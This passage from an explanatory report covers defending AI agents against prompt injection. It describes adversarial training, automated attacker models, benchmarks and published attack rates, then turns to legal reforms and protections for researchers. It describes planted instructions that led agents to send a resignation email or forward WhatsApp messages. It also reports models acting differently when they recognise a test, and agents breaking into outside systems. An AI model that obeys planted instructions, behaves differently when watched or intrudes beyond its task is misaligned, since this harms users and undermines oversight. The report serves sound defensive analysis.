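4. Give the article with the planted exercise to the model in training, and adjust its parameters to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

The position of an instruction determines which answer is right, so nobody has to label examples by hand. The random position matters because a model might otherwise learn only to ignore the end of a document. Training on the model's own answers avoids changing its style or abilities more than necessary.

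For each example, the training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

In this formula, w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to a change in these probabilities. The two models are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the summary while cutting that of the translation to a tenth of its original value, the loss falls to about 0.55.

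The model learned to reject the translation request, even though it was harmless, because it appeared in the wrong place. This lesson is broad enough to cover attacks with unfamiliar goals. But an assistant trained this way may also ignore a helpful instruction in an email, such as Ben's request to send the contract as a PDF.

### Training an attacker

SecAlign's exercises rely on attack styles that people already know. OpenAI instead trained a model to invent attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process:

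1. The attacker model gets a goal, such as making the agent send an email the user didn't ask for, and drafts a planted instruction.
2. A simulator runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model uses that record to revise the draft, repeats this several times, and submits a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker model more likely to repeat strategies that succeed.
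5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, so that it learns to ignore them and continue with the user's task. The attacker model then looks for weaknesses in the new version.

In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

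OpenAI hopes to find such weaknesses before criminals do. Its attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. The model has also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers missed, some of which led the agent through dozens of steps. But criminals can still succeed with an attack that the model never tried.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams that target people. According to Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, the company said in March 2026 that its defences treat injections like social engineering aimed at employees.

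### Drills for agents

The equivalent of a simulated phishing campaign is a test in which researchers plant instructions and count how often an agent follows them. *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark researchers used for CaMeL, started with 629 test cases, each combining an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. For example, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

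After the test, ordinary software checks whether the agent sent the data or moved any money, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request from the user. If the agent can't complete that request, its failure to carry out the attack is no evidence that it resists trickery.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to show how much the choice of attacks matters. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks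 also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, though they had been developed only on office tasks.

Public contests bring in many more attackers. In one run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models (Dziemian, 2026). Participants had to get the agent to do something harmful without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the models differed sharply in how often they failed, and that the more capable ones were not always more resistant.

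### One model with five attack rates

AI companies now publish the results of such drills in system cards, the safety reports that come with new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported these attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Size | Basic rate | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Contest attacks that had worked on several models | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | 0.1% | Not reported |
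| Computer use | An automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 14 scenarios, 200 tries each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | An automated attacker trained on the test scenarios | 40 scenarios, 200 tries each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same kind of attacker, with longer and more varied training | 40 scenarios, 200 tries each | 56.87% | 12.80% |

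The safeguards are probes that look for planted instructions in text from tools before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

A vendor could truthfully use the 0.1% figure to advertise Fable 5.1 or the 57% figure to warn customers about it. Even the zero result doesn't rule out vulnerabilities, because if 2.7% of similar browser scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 110 would still find none about 5% of the time.

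The two coding rates also have an unexpected cause, Anthropic's own filters. When these filters flag a request as potentially useful for hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model handled about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker. Every successful attack was against it, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Filters meant to prevent hacking had therefore made the product easier to trick. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact, but customers buy the whole product, so the 57% rate is more relevant to them than Fable 5.1's rate of zero.

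According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It also refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested. Resisting strangers' instructions and refusing a user's harmful requests are separate skills, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

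OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model resisted attacks rather than how often they worked. Resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user typed instructions meant to override the developer's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on the previous generation, GPT-5.6, also worked more often through tools and outside content than when typed into a chat.

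OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 57% can't show which company's product is safer. OpenAI's figure is an average over attacks from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. Anthropic's figure comes from an outside company's attacker, which had practised on the test scenarios.

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a somewhat fairer comparison because it uses the same attacks on every model. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time and against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time. For most other companies' models, the figure was between 24% and 53%. But Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that contest participants had recently attacked, since some of the benchmark's attacks would have been written for those models.

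The most reliable comparisons are between the table's last two columns, which differ only in safeguards. Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards reduced the rate by more than three-quarters.

Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Models may also recognise a test, much as an employee may recognise a phishing drill and be careful only that day. Anthropic had an automated judge study internal signals from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from a general audit of the model's behaviour, the judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company said little about how much this changed the behaviour, or in which direction. The audit covered much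 more than prompt injection, so the effect on attack rates is unknown.

### A hundred tries at 1%

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts and each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%.

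| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model becomes ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is easy for someone sending emails by computer. At OpenAI's rate of 0.21%, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time.

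Real attempts are rarely independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so successes cluster. Suppose nine out of ten assistants never obey a planted instruction and the tenth does so 10% of the time. The average rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one assistant at random and tries a hundred times has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine times out of ten the target can't be tricked.

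The published results show this clustering. In a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%. Claude Fable 5 obeyed 2.5% of the attacks in Anthropic's computer-use test. At that rate, 200 independent tries would have succeeded in nearly all 14 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only six.

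The formula can also underestimate the risk because it gives every attempt the same chance of success, while a person who sees how an assistant responds can improve the wording each time. A vendor can limit this by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages, which reduces k and may be easier than reducing p further.

For Anna's employer, an agent's average failure rate matters less than which situations it fails in. CAISI found that an agent might readily send a harmless email to a stranger but seldom carry out a long plan to steal files and demand a ransom. An agent with a low average failure rate could still have a high rate for the one action that would ruin the company.

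### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Developers have accepted much of this criticism. Anthropic warns in its system card that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it uses automated attackers. But it argues that its harshest tests are harder to withstand than real attacks. The attacker in these tests practises on the exact test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each, while a criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt.

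The argument about detection is reasonable, but the argument about inside knowledge is weaker. CAISI's attacks worked in three simulated environments that were not used to develop them. Many companies also use the same few assistants, so a criminal can buy a subscription and practise on the product itself without any victim noticing the failed attempts.

Later results are better than the 2025 finding might suggest. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 87% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 57% against Fable 5.1, or 13% when Fable 5.1 was used with the probes. However, Gray Swan trained its earlier attacker on older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the newer ones. If it trained the stronger attacker the same way, the test didn't include an attacker adapted to Fable 5.1. An attacker that could practise on the new model might do better, but the test can't show how much.

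### The same lesson for every copy

A company that wants 20,000 employees to recognise a new scam has to reach each of them, and some will forget. OpenAI, by contrast, sent its retrained agent to every Atlas user at once. With a similar update, Anna's assistant could learn from an attack on a company she has never heard of.

The copies also share any weakness that the training missed. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

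Suppose a phishing email fools 2% of people, and a planted instruction has a 2% chance of fooling a particular model. An attacker sends the email to a thousand people and the instruction to a thousand assistants that run on that model. The email will fool about 20 people, and almost certainly at least one. If the assistants all respond identically, the instruction has a 98% chance of fooling none of them and a 2% chance of fooling all thousand. The average is 20 in both cases, but sharing a model makes losses rarer and larger. In practice, the assistants have different settings and some randomness in their output, so the result would be somewhere between these extremes.

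Switching to another company's model may not provide much diversity. In Gray Swan's contest, some families of attacks worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models follow instructions in similar ways. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but attacks that beat the less resistant models seldom worked on the more resistant ones. A company that uses a second model as a backup should check how well that model resists attacks, as Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.8 shows.

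People still have one advantage, because somebody among a thousand employees will probably find the email odd and report it, whereas if every copy of a model accepts it, none will. Developers can partly make up for this by watching for attacks across all their customers and training their models on what they find, as OpenAI does.

### Training the people who approve

Many agents ask a person to confirm important actions, so the person can be tricked too. OpenAI advises Atlas users to check that the action is correct and any information shared is appropriate, and to give narrow instructions instead of telling the agent to read their email and do whatever is needed. Atlas also has a "Watch Mode" intended to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites, according to Fortune (2025).

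This is sensible advice, but Anna's request was already narrow. A confirmation message would have helped her only if it showed the new address and she noticed it. Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "OK" without reading, makes noticing it less likely.

Airport screeners have a similar problem, because they look at X-rays of bags all day and almost never see a weapon. Some airports' software occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An employer could do the same with approval requests. If Anna handles 50 requests a day, one harmless fake a week would give her something to refuse about once in every 250 requests, and her employer would learn how often she catches the fakes.

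Phishing training has had disappointing results in trials, so drills on fake approval requests might not achieve much either. But approval requests may suit training better than email, because an approver has to check only a few details, such as the recipient and the file. An employer could test this by giving the drills to a random half of its staff and comparing how many fake requests each half approves.

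Even an alert supervisor can't refuse a request they never see. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which a malicious tool changed how an agent used a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker while seeming to send an ordinary one. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) argues that this made approval prompts irrelevant, which is true of prompts that approve a tool permanently. A prompt showing the real recipient and full content of every message could still have exposed the theft, but it would also have interrupted the user much more often.

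Anthropic has reduced its reliance on approvals. Its coding agent, Claude Code, now defaults to auto mode, in which a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions and the probes check incoming text. A classifier doesn't become less accurate after checking a thousand requests in a day, but if it wrongly allows an action for one user, it will probably allow the same action for others. Anthropic notes that an attack has to get past both the classifier and the probes, though this helps less if the same wording can fool both.

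### What a vendor could honestly promise

Training offers no guarantee, so a vendor can promise only what it has measured. Anthropic's coding tests come close to what a customer would need. Anthropic ran the same attacks with and without the safeguards, reported how many tries the attacker had, and counted failures by scenario as well as by attempt. A vendor that reported only "99.9% resistant" would leave out the kind of attacker, and Fable 5.1's attack success rate went from 0.1% to 57% when the kind of attacker changed.

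The vendor also has to specify which threat the drills test. These drills mostly measure whether an agent carries out an instruction that an attacker planted. They may not show whether it repeats a false claim from an invoice, or accepts a forged notice about Ben's address that contains no instruction.

Outsiders can test trained resistance more easily than they can inspect the policies inside a system like CaMeL, because testing requires only access to the product and permission to attack it. Gray Swan's contests provide both, and CAISI has published its improvements to AgentDojo for anyone to use. But the results soon go out of date. A vendor that replaces the underlying model, or sends some requests to an older one, has to run the tests again.

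This training seems less burdensome than designs that restrict an agent's actions. The training behind Meta-SecAlign adds no computation when the model runs, and users don't have to do anything. The main drawback is that a model may learn to ignore instructions it should have followed, which tests can also measure. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a separate guard model in front of an agent's tools, reports both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. It also uses AgentDyn, in which some instructions from third parties are helpful. A test of Anna's assistant should likewise include some genuine notices from Ben.

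## Would new legal standards do better than existing law?

Anna's attacker may escape liability under the CFAA, because a court could decide that sending an email isn't access. Her assistant's vendor may also escape liability, because no federal statute specifically requires it to limit what a tricked assistant can do. Legislators could change the rules for attackers, companies, or both, or leave everything to the courts.

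A new rule should punish harmful trickery without punishing people who mislead machines for good reasons. Four cases can test such a rule. It should punish the attacker who redirects Anna's contract, and the founder of a driverless-car firm who alters stop signs near a rival's plant, causing a crash. It should not punish a woman who walks down a shopping street in make-up that defeats face recognition and steals nothing, or a researcher with a paid account who gets a chatbot to write malicious code and then reports the wording to its developer.

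| Option | Redirected document | Altered stop sign | Make-up | Researcher's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the courts | Perhaps fraud or trade-secret theft; hacking is uncertain | Ordinary crimes cover it | Probably lawful | Prosecution unlikely, lawsuit possible |
| Widen "exceeds authorized access" | Caught, if the wording names the attacker | Missed | Lawful | No new liability on the researcher's own account |
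| Create an offence of deceiving a machine | Caught, if it covers private information | Caught, if it covers danger to people | Lawful, if it requires intended harm | Lawful, on the same condition |
| Impose a duty of care on deployers | Vendor or employer may have to pay; attacker unaffected | Carmaker may have to pay; founder unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected, though the company may want the report kept quiet |
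| Grant a safe harbour for named controls | Company protected if it had the control | Carmaker protected on the same terms | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### Leaving it to the courts

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that judges can already apply agency, tort and contract law to what AI agents do, and that California now bars defendants from blaming the AI for the harm. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, doubts that rewriting the CFAA for AI agents would help, because such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

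Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, shows how old legal principles can apply to software agents. In agency law, an agent's authority extends only as far as the task it was given, so Wu would have courts consider whose task a software agent was performing. A shopping agent would share its customer's permission to use a site, wherever its provider's servers were, unless the provider used the visit for its own projects. Wu was writing about disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity, and would leave most of them to contract and tort, but the reasoning also fits Anna's case. The task she gave was to send the contract to Ben, so a court could hold that her permission did not extend to sending it to a stranger.

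This approach leaves the law uncertain until courts decide the cases. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks existing laws may cover this year's AI break-ins but expects "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenEvidence's three suits produced no ruling on prompt injection. But the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* nine months after Amazon sued, which is faster than Congress usually passes a law.

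Waiting would also do little harm in the stop sign case. The founder has vandalised a road sign and caused an injury, and prosecutors can charge him for both without deciding whether a sign transmits information to a car. New law helps more where the only harm is to information, or where the threat of a lawsuit would stop someone from doing something useful.

### Widening "exceeds authorized access"

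Khanna would amend the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" covers making an authorized system act outside the objectives its user approved. That wording describes what happened to Anna better than any current provision of the statute.

However, the amendment would have to be worded to apply to whoever caused the agent to act. Under the present definition, the person who exceeds authorized access is the person using the computer. If Congress only added Khanna's phrase, the offender might be Anna, who did nothing wrong, or the assistant, which can't commit a crime.

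It would also bring back the question of purpose that the Supreme Court tried to remove in *Van Buren*. Websites already try to influence visiting agents. A shop might include a line telling them to recommend its extended warranty, and an agent that did so would be going beyond what its user wanted. Few people would call this hacking, though it may be underhanded. Congress could answer this objection by limiting the change to people who knowingly cause an agent to hand over private information or property without the consent of anyone entitled to give it.

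The altered sign and the make-up wearer would still fall outside the amendment, because the CFAA offences that depend on this phrase require the defendant to obtain information or something of value. The researcher would face no new liability for a jailbreak, because the amendment refers to the user's objectives and the researcher is the user. But the amendment would not settle the older argument that a jailbreak enters a forbidden area of the model.

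### Making it a crime to deceive a machine

Britain's and Germany's fraud laws already cover lies told to machines. An American offence on that model could avoid the question of access altogether. A person might commit it if they

1. gave an automated system false information, or an instruction they had no authority to give;
2. knew that the system was likely to act on it without its user's or owner's agreement; and
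3. intended to take property or private information, to cause financial loss, or to put someone in danger.

Anna's attacker meets all three conditions. So does the man in Calo and colleagues' example whose television advertisement makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location.

People often mislead machines. They give websites a false birthday, use browsers that identify themselves as other browsers, and run programs that make random searches to confuse advertisers. An offence without the third condition would make all of them criminals, along with the woman in the shopping street.

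The third condition also addresses a problem Calo and colleagues raised about how to distinguish the stop sign case from the make-up case. They argued that physical harm can't distinguish them, because tricking a car won't always hurt anyone and fooling a camera sometimes could. Intent works better, because the founder meant to make a rival's cars unsafe, while the woman only wanted to shop without being identified. The law should also state that avoiding identification is not in itself a loss to the camera's owner. Prosecutors don't need the new offence to charge a shoplifter who wears the same make-up, because she has already committed theft.

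A similar clarification would protect the researcher. Companies often spend money investigating a jailbreak, and if that spending counted as a loss the researcher intended, almost any test could become a crime.

This new offence fits the four cases better than the other options aimed at attackers, but it might add less than it first appears to, because wire fraud already covers many schemes to obtain money and confidential business information. It would matter most when an attacker takes something private with no commercial value, such as a patient's letters or the location of someone in hiding. Congress could perhaps cover those cases with a short amendment and leave ordinary fraud to existing law.

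### A duty of care on those who deploy agents

Changing the criminal law won't help much if the police can't find the attacker, so Khanna also proposes a negligence-based duty on deployers to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection. A statute could let customers sue even when their loss is purely financial, and limit the vendor's power to disclaim the duty in small print.

A rule that excuses AI developers when their customers misuse a tool need not excuse a vendor that failed to limit what a stranger's email could do. Companies object to paying for what criminals do with their products, and according to *The Fulcrum*'s summary, a federal policy framework includes the position that AI developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools (The Fulcrum). Anna's vendor would say that this is what happened. But the attacker turned Anna's own tool against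 her, by a method the vendor had known about for years, rather than buying a tool to use against someone.

The duty should also depend on what each party controls. A dentist who buys an AI assistant for the front desk can decide which files it may open but can't redesign how it handles addresses. If the statute put the whole duty on "deployers", the dentist might have to pay for a weakness that only the vendor could fix.

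A new EU product-liability directive will make claims over software easier. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that it takes effect in December. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of personal data. It could help the person hurt in the stop sign crash, and the manufacturer couldn't reduce its liability merely because a third party contributed to the harm. But it would not help Anna's company, which isn't a private individual and whose contract was leaked rather than destroyed.

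A duty of care doesn't restrict the make-up wearer or the researcher, since it applies to neither. But it could make the researcher's position more awkward, because a company that has received a report about a weakness can no longer claim that it didn't know. A careless company might therefore prefer that nobody test its product, and might threaten those who do.

### Bills written for agents that break in

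Most of the proposals before Congress respond to the intrusions of July 2026. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, the difficulty is that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. In Anna's case the intent is clear but the access is doubtful, so a bill that fixes one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

CyberScoop's October reporting shows little agreement even on how the law should address the break-ins. Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Bailey said he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought a company might have lacked the necessary knowledge the first time, but not after several incidents (Johnson). Others preferred the FTC, civil suits or new laws.

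Kajunju's argument supports a negligence claim better than a criminal charge. Knowing that agents sometimes escape makes the harm foreseeable, but it isn't the same as knowing that a particular agent will enter a particular system. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that repeated incidents could make negligence suits easier to win. FBI director Kash Patel, meanwhile, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

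On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) adds that federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and that Murphy wants executives to face possible prison time.

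The part about developers is more promising because it depends on safeguards that a court can examine. The part about operators is harder to apply because it requires recklessness, which means ignoring a known risk. If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, it can't be reckless, so a court would have to decide whether the people who ran it were. The bill also might not cover Anna's vendor, because it concerns agents that hack, and her assistant opened only files it was allowed to open.

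Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would do more for people whose agents fail them. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A June draft included an FTC registry of trusted agents and technical standards identified by NIST (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026). It would also have required agents' providers to act as a prudent person would, keep records that users can review, and accept duties that no contract could waive (FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*). If these duties covered Anna's assistant, her side could use the records to show where the new address came from and argue that a prudent person would have checked it before sending a confidential contract there.

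Several other proposals deal with particular parts of the problem:

- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims over them (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Semafor's Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
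- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would require NIST security standards for agents, according to Nair (2026).
- A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day (Representative Ted Lieu's office).
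- Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).

At the hearing, Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The crash at the altered sign might qualify if the law treated a driverless car as an agent. Anna's leak would not qualify. That seems right, because nobody can yet build a general assistant that is never tricked by a planted sentence, and strict liability for every leak would work much like a tax on offering such an assistant.

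None of this is close to becoming law. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in Congress this session, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has opposed exempting AI labs from liability.

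Private groups are testing existing law in the meantime. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face intrusion. The group seeks a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, but no money. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

### Can hacking be narrow and security broad?

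Calo and colleagues wanted a narrow definition of hacking and a broad duty of security, and admitted that the two were in tension. They answered that prosecutors and the FTC need not use the same definition.

Criminal law and security duties can mostly be kept separate because they concern different people. Criminal law is about whether the attacker deserves punishment, while a security duty is about whether the company took enough care, and it can cover accidents in which nobody did anything wrong. A court could therefore find, without contradiction, that Anna's attacker accessed nothing and that her vendor was careless.

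Narrow hacking law can help enforce a broad duty of security. A company can't learn how easily people trick its product unless someone tries, and outsiders will try more readily if the attempt isn't a crime. Calo and colleagues recommended both rules, with clearer limits on prosecutors under the CFAA and an exemption for research into how well AI systems resist attack.

Some laws still tie the company's duties to what the attacker did. Florida's breach-notification law defines a breach as unauthorized access to personal data. If a judge held in a criminal case that emailing malicious instructions to an AI system isn't "access", a company might argue that it had no breach to report. Legislators can prevent that argument by defining a breach by what happened to the data, as the GDPR does by including unauthorized disclosure.

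A general duty to resist trickery could also push shops to buy cameras that see through make-up, and the woman in the make-up case would lose her privacy even though no law prohibited what she did. The FTC's unfairness test largely avoids this problem because it requires injury to consumers, and a camera that fails to recognise a shopper seldom injures one. A statute that simply required every AI system to withstand adversarial inputs would not have this limit.

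### Protecting people who test AI systems

The researcher in the fourth case has the most to fear from legal uncertainty. The CFAA has no exemption for research, and a company can sue the researcher under it as well as report them to the police.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, under a policy that Bailey helped to develop. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who uses the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner. The policy also allows charges for exceeding authorized access only when code or configuration divides the system into areas, which rules out cases based only on terms of service. A jailbreaker could argue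 that a refusal learned in training does not divide a system in this way.

This protection is valuable, but the department can withdraw it at any time, and it doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors. It also focuses on security flaws, while many people who test chatbots are looking for other problems. A researcher who tricks a model into showing racial bias, or into giving a teenager dangerous advice, may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

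Researchers tried to close part of that gap by asking the US Copyright Office to exempt tests for bias and other harmful output from the digital-locks rule. Pathway later cited this request in its defence. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the exemption, but in October 2024 the Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office found that the researchers' main difficulties came from companies' terms of service and account suspensions, which the exemption would not change.

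The decision was a partial victory for researchers, because those who only type prompts need no exemption if an ordinary prompt doesn't bypass a lock. But the Office's view doesn't bind judges, and it doesn't help someone whose account a company has closed.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed to remedy that with two voluntary promises from AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such testing, or would at least offer a fair appeal. They also suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who gets access, since a company that picks its own testers may avoid the most critical ones.

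The main worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers. A company can't tell from one prompt whether its author wants to fix a model or build malware, but it can check whether the person used their own account, avoided other people's data, stopped once they had shown that the flaw existed, and reported it promptly. A criminal could imitate some of this, but would gain little from reporting the method to the company that can block it.

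Companies have taken some steps themselves. In 2024 Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many subjects. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, published a model safe harbour for AI research, under which a company agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized and not to sue over it. These promises help researchers with the companies that make them, but they don't stop third parties from suing, and invitation-only schemes exclude researchers who aren't invited.

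Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for public-interest research. Peers tried to add one through a data bill in early 2025, but the government rejected it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards. Until Parliament enacts one, a researcher who plants a test instruction in someone else's live AI assistant must either have the owner's permission or rely on prosecutors not to bring charges.

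Portugal adopted such a defence in 2025, but it excludes methods including phishing and social engineering. These exclusions protect employees from being tricked by researchers. Applied literally to a language model, they might also exclude any test of prompt injection, because such a test has to trick the model. A defence for AI research should therefore distinguish between deceiving a person and deceiving a program, and it should cover harmful output as well as security flaws. It should also apply to private lawsuits, which a prosecutor's promise not to bring charges doesn't prevent.

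### Which controls should the law name?

A safe harbour would reward companies for adopting particular controls. It would give a vendor certainty before an attack and a small firm an affordable way to show it had been careful. But the law might name the wrong controls and give companies little reason to go beyond them.

In the invented example used earlier, file limits costing Anna's company $8,000 a year cut the expected loss from $20,000 to $4,000. This time, its clients bear the loss, and the company could instead run a staff course, also invented, that costs $1,000 and cuts the loss to $19,000. A company that has to pay for careless losses would buy the file limits, and the total yearly cost, including the remaining expected loss, would be $12,000. If the law gave full immunity to any company that ran the course, the company could spend only $1,000 and leave its clients with an expected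 loss of $19,000.

Password rules show how long a weak control can last. For years, employers made staff change their passwords every few months, partly on NIST's advice. NIST reversed that advice in 2017 because people tend to make small, predictable changes to their old passwords. The payment card industry's 2022 standard still required a change every 90 days for some accounts.

A safe harbour modelled on Ohio's could lead to this mistake with AI, because it rewards companies for following recognised frameworks, which mostly describe processes. Alder, the invented vendor that runs monthly tests but leaves its assistant's email unrestricted, might qualify even though the assistant would have sent Anna's contract to the attacker. Birch would not qualify without the paperwork, even though its approval window might have stopped the theft.

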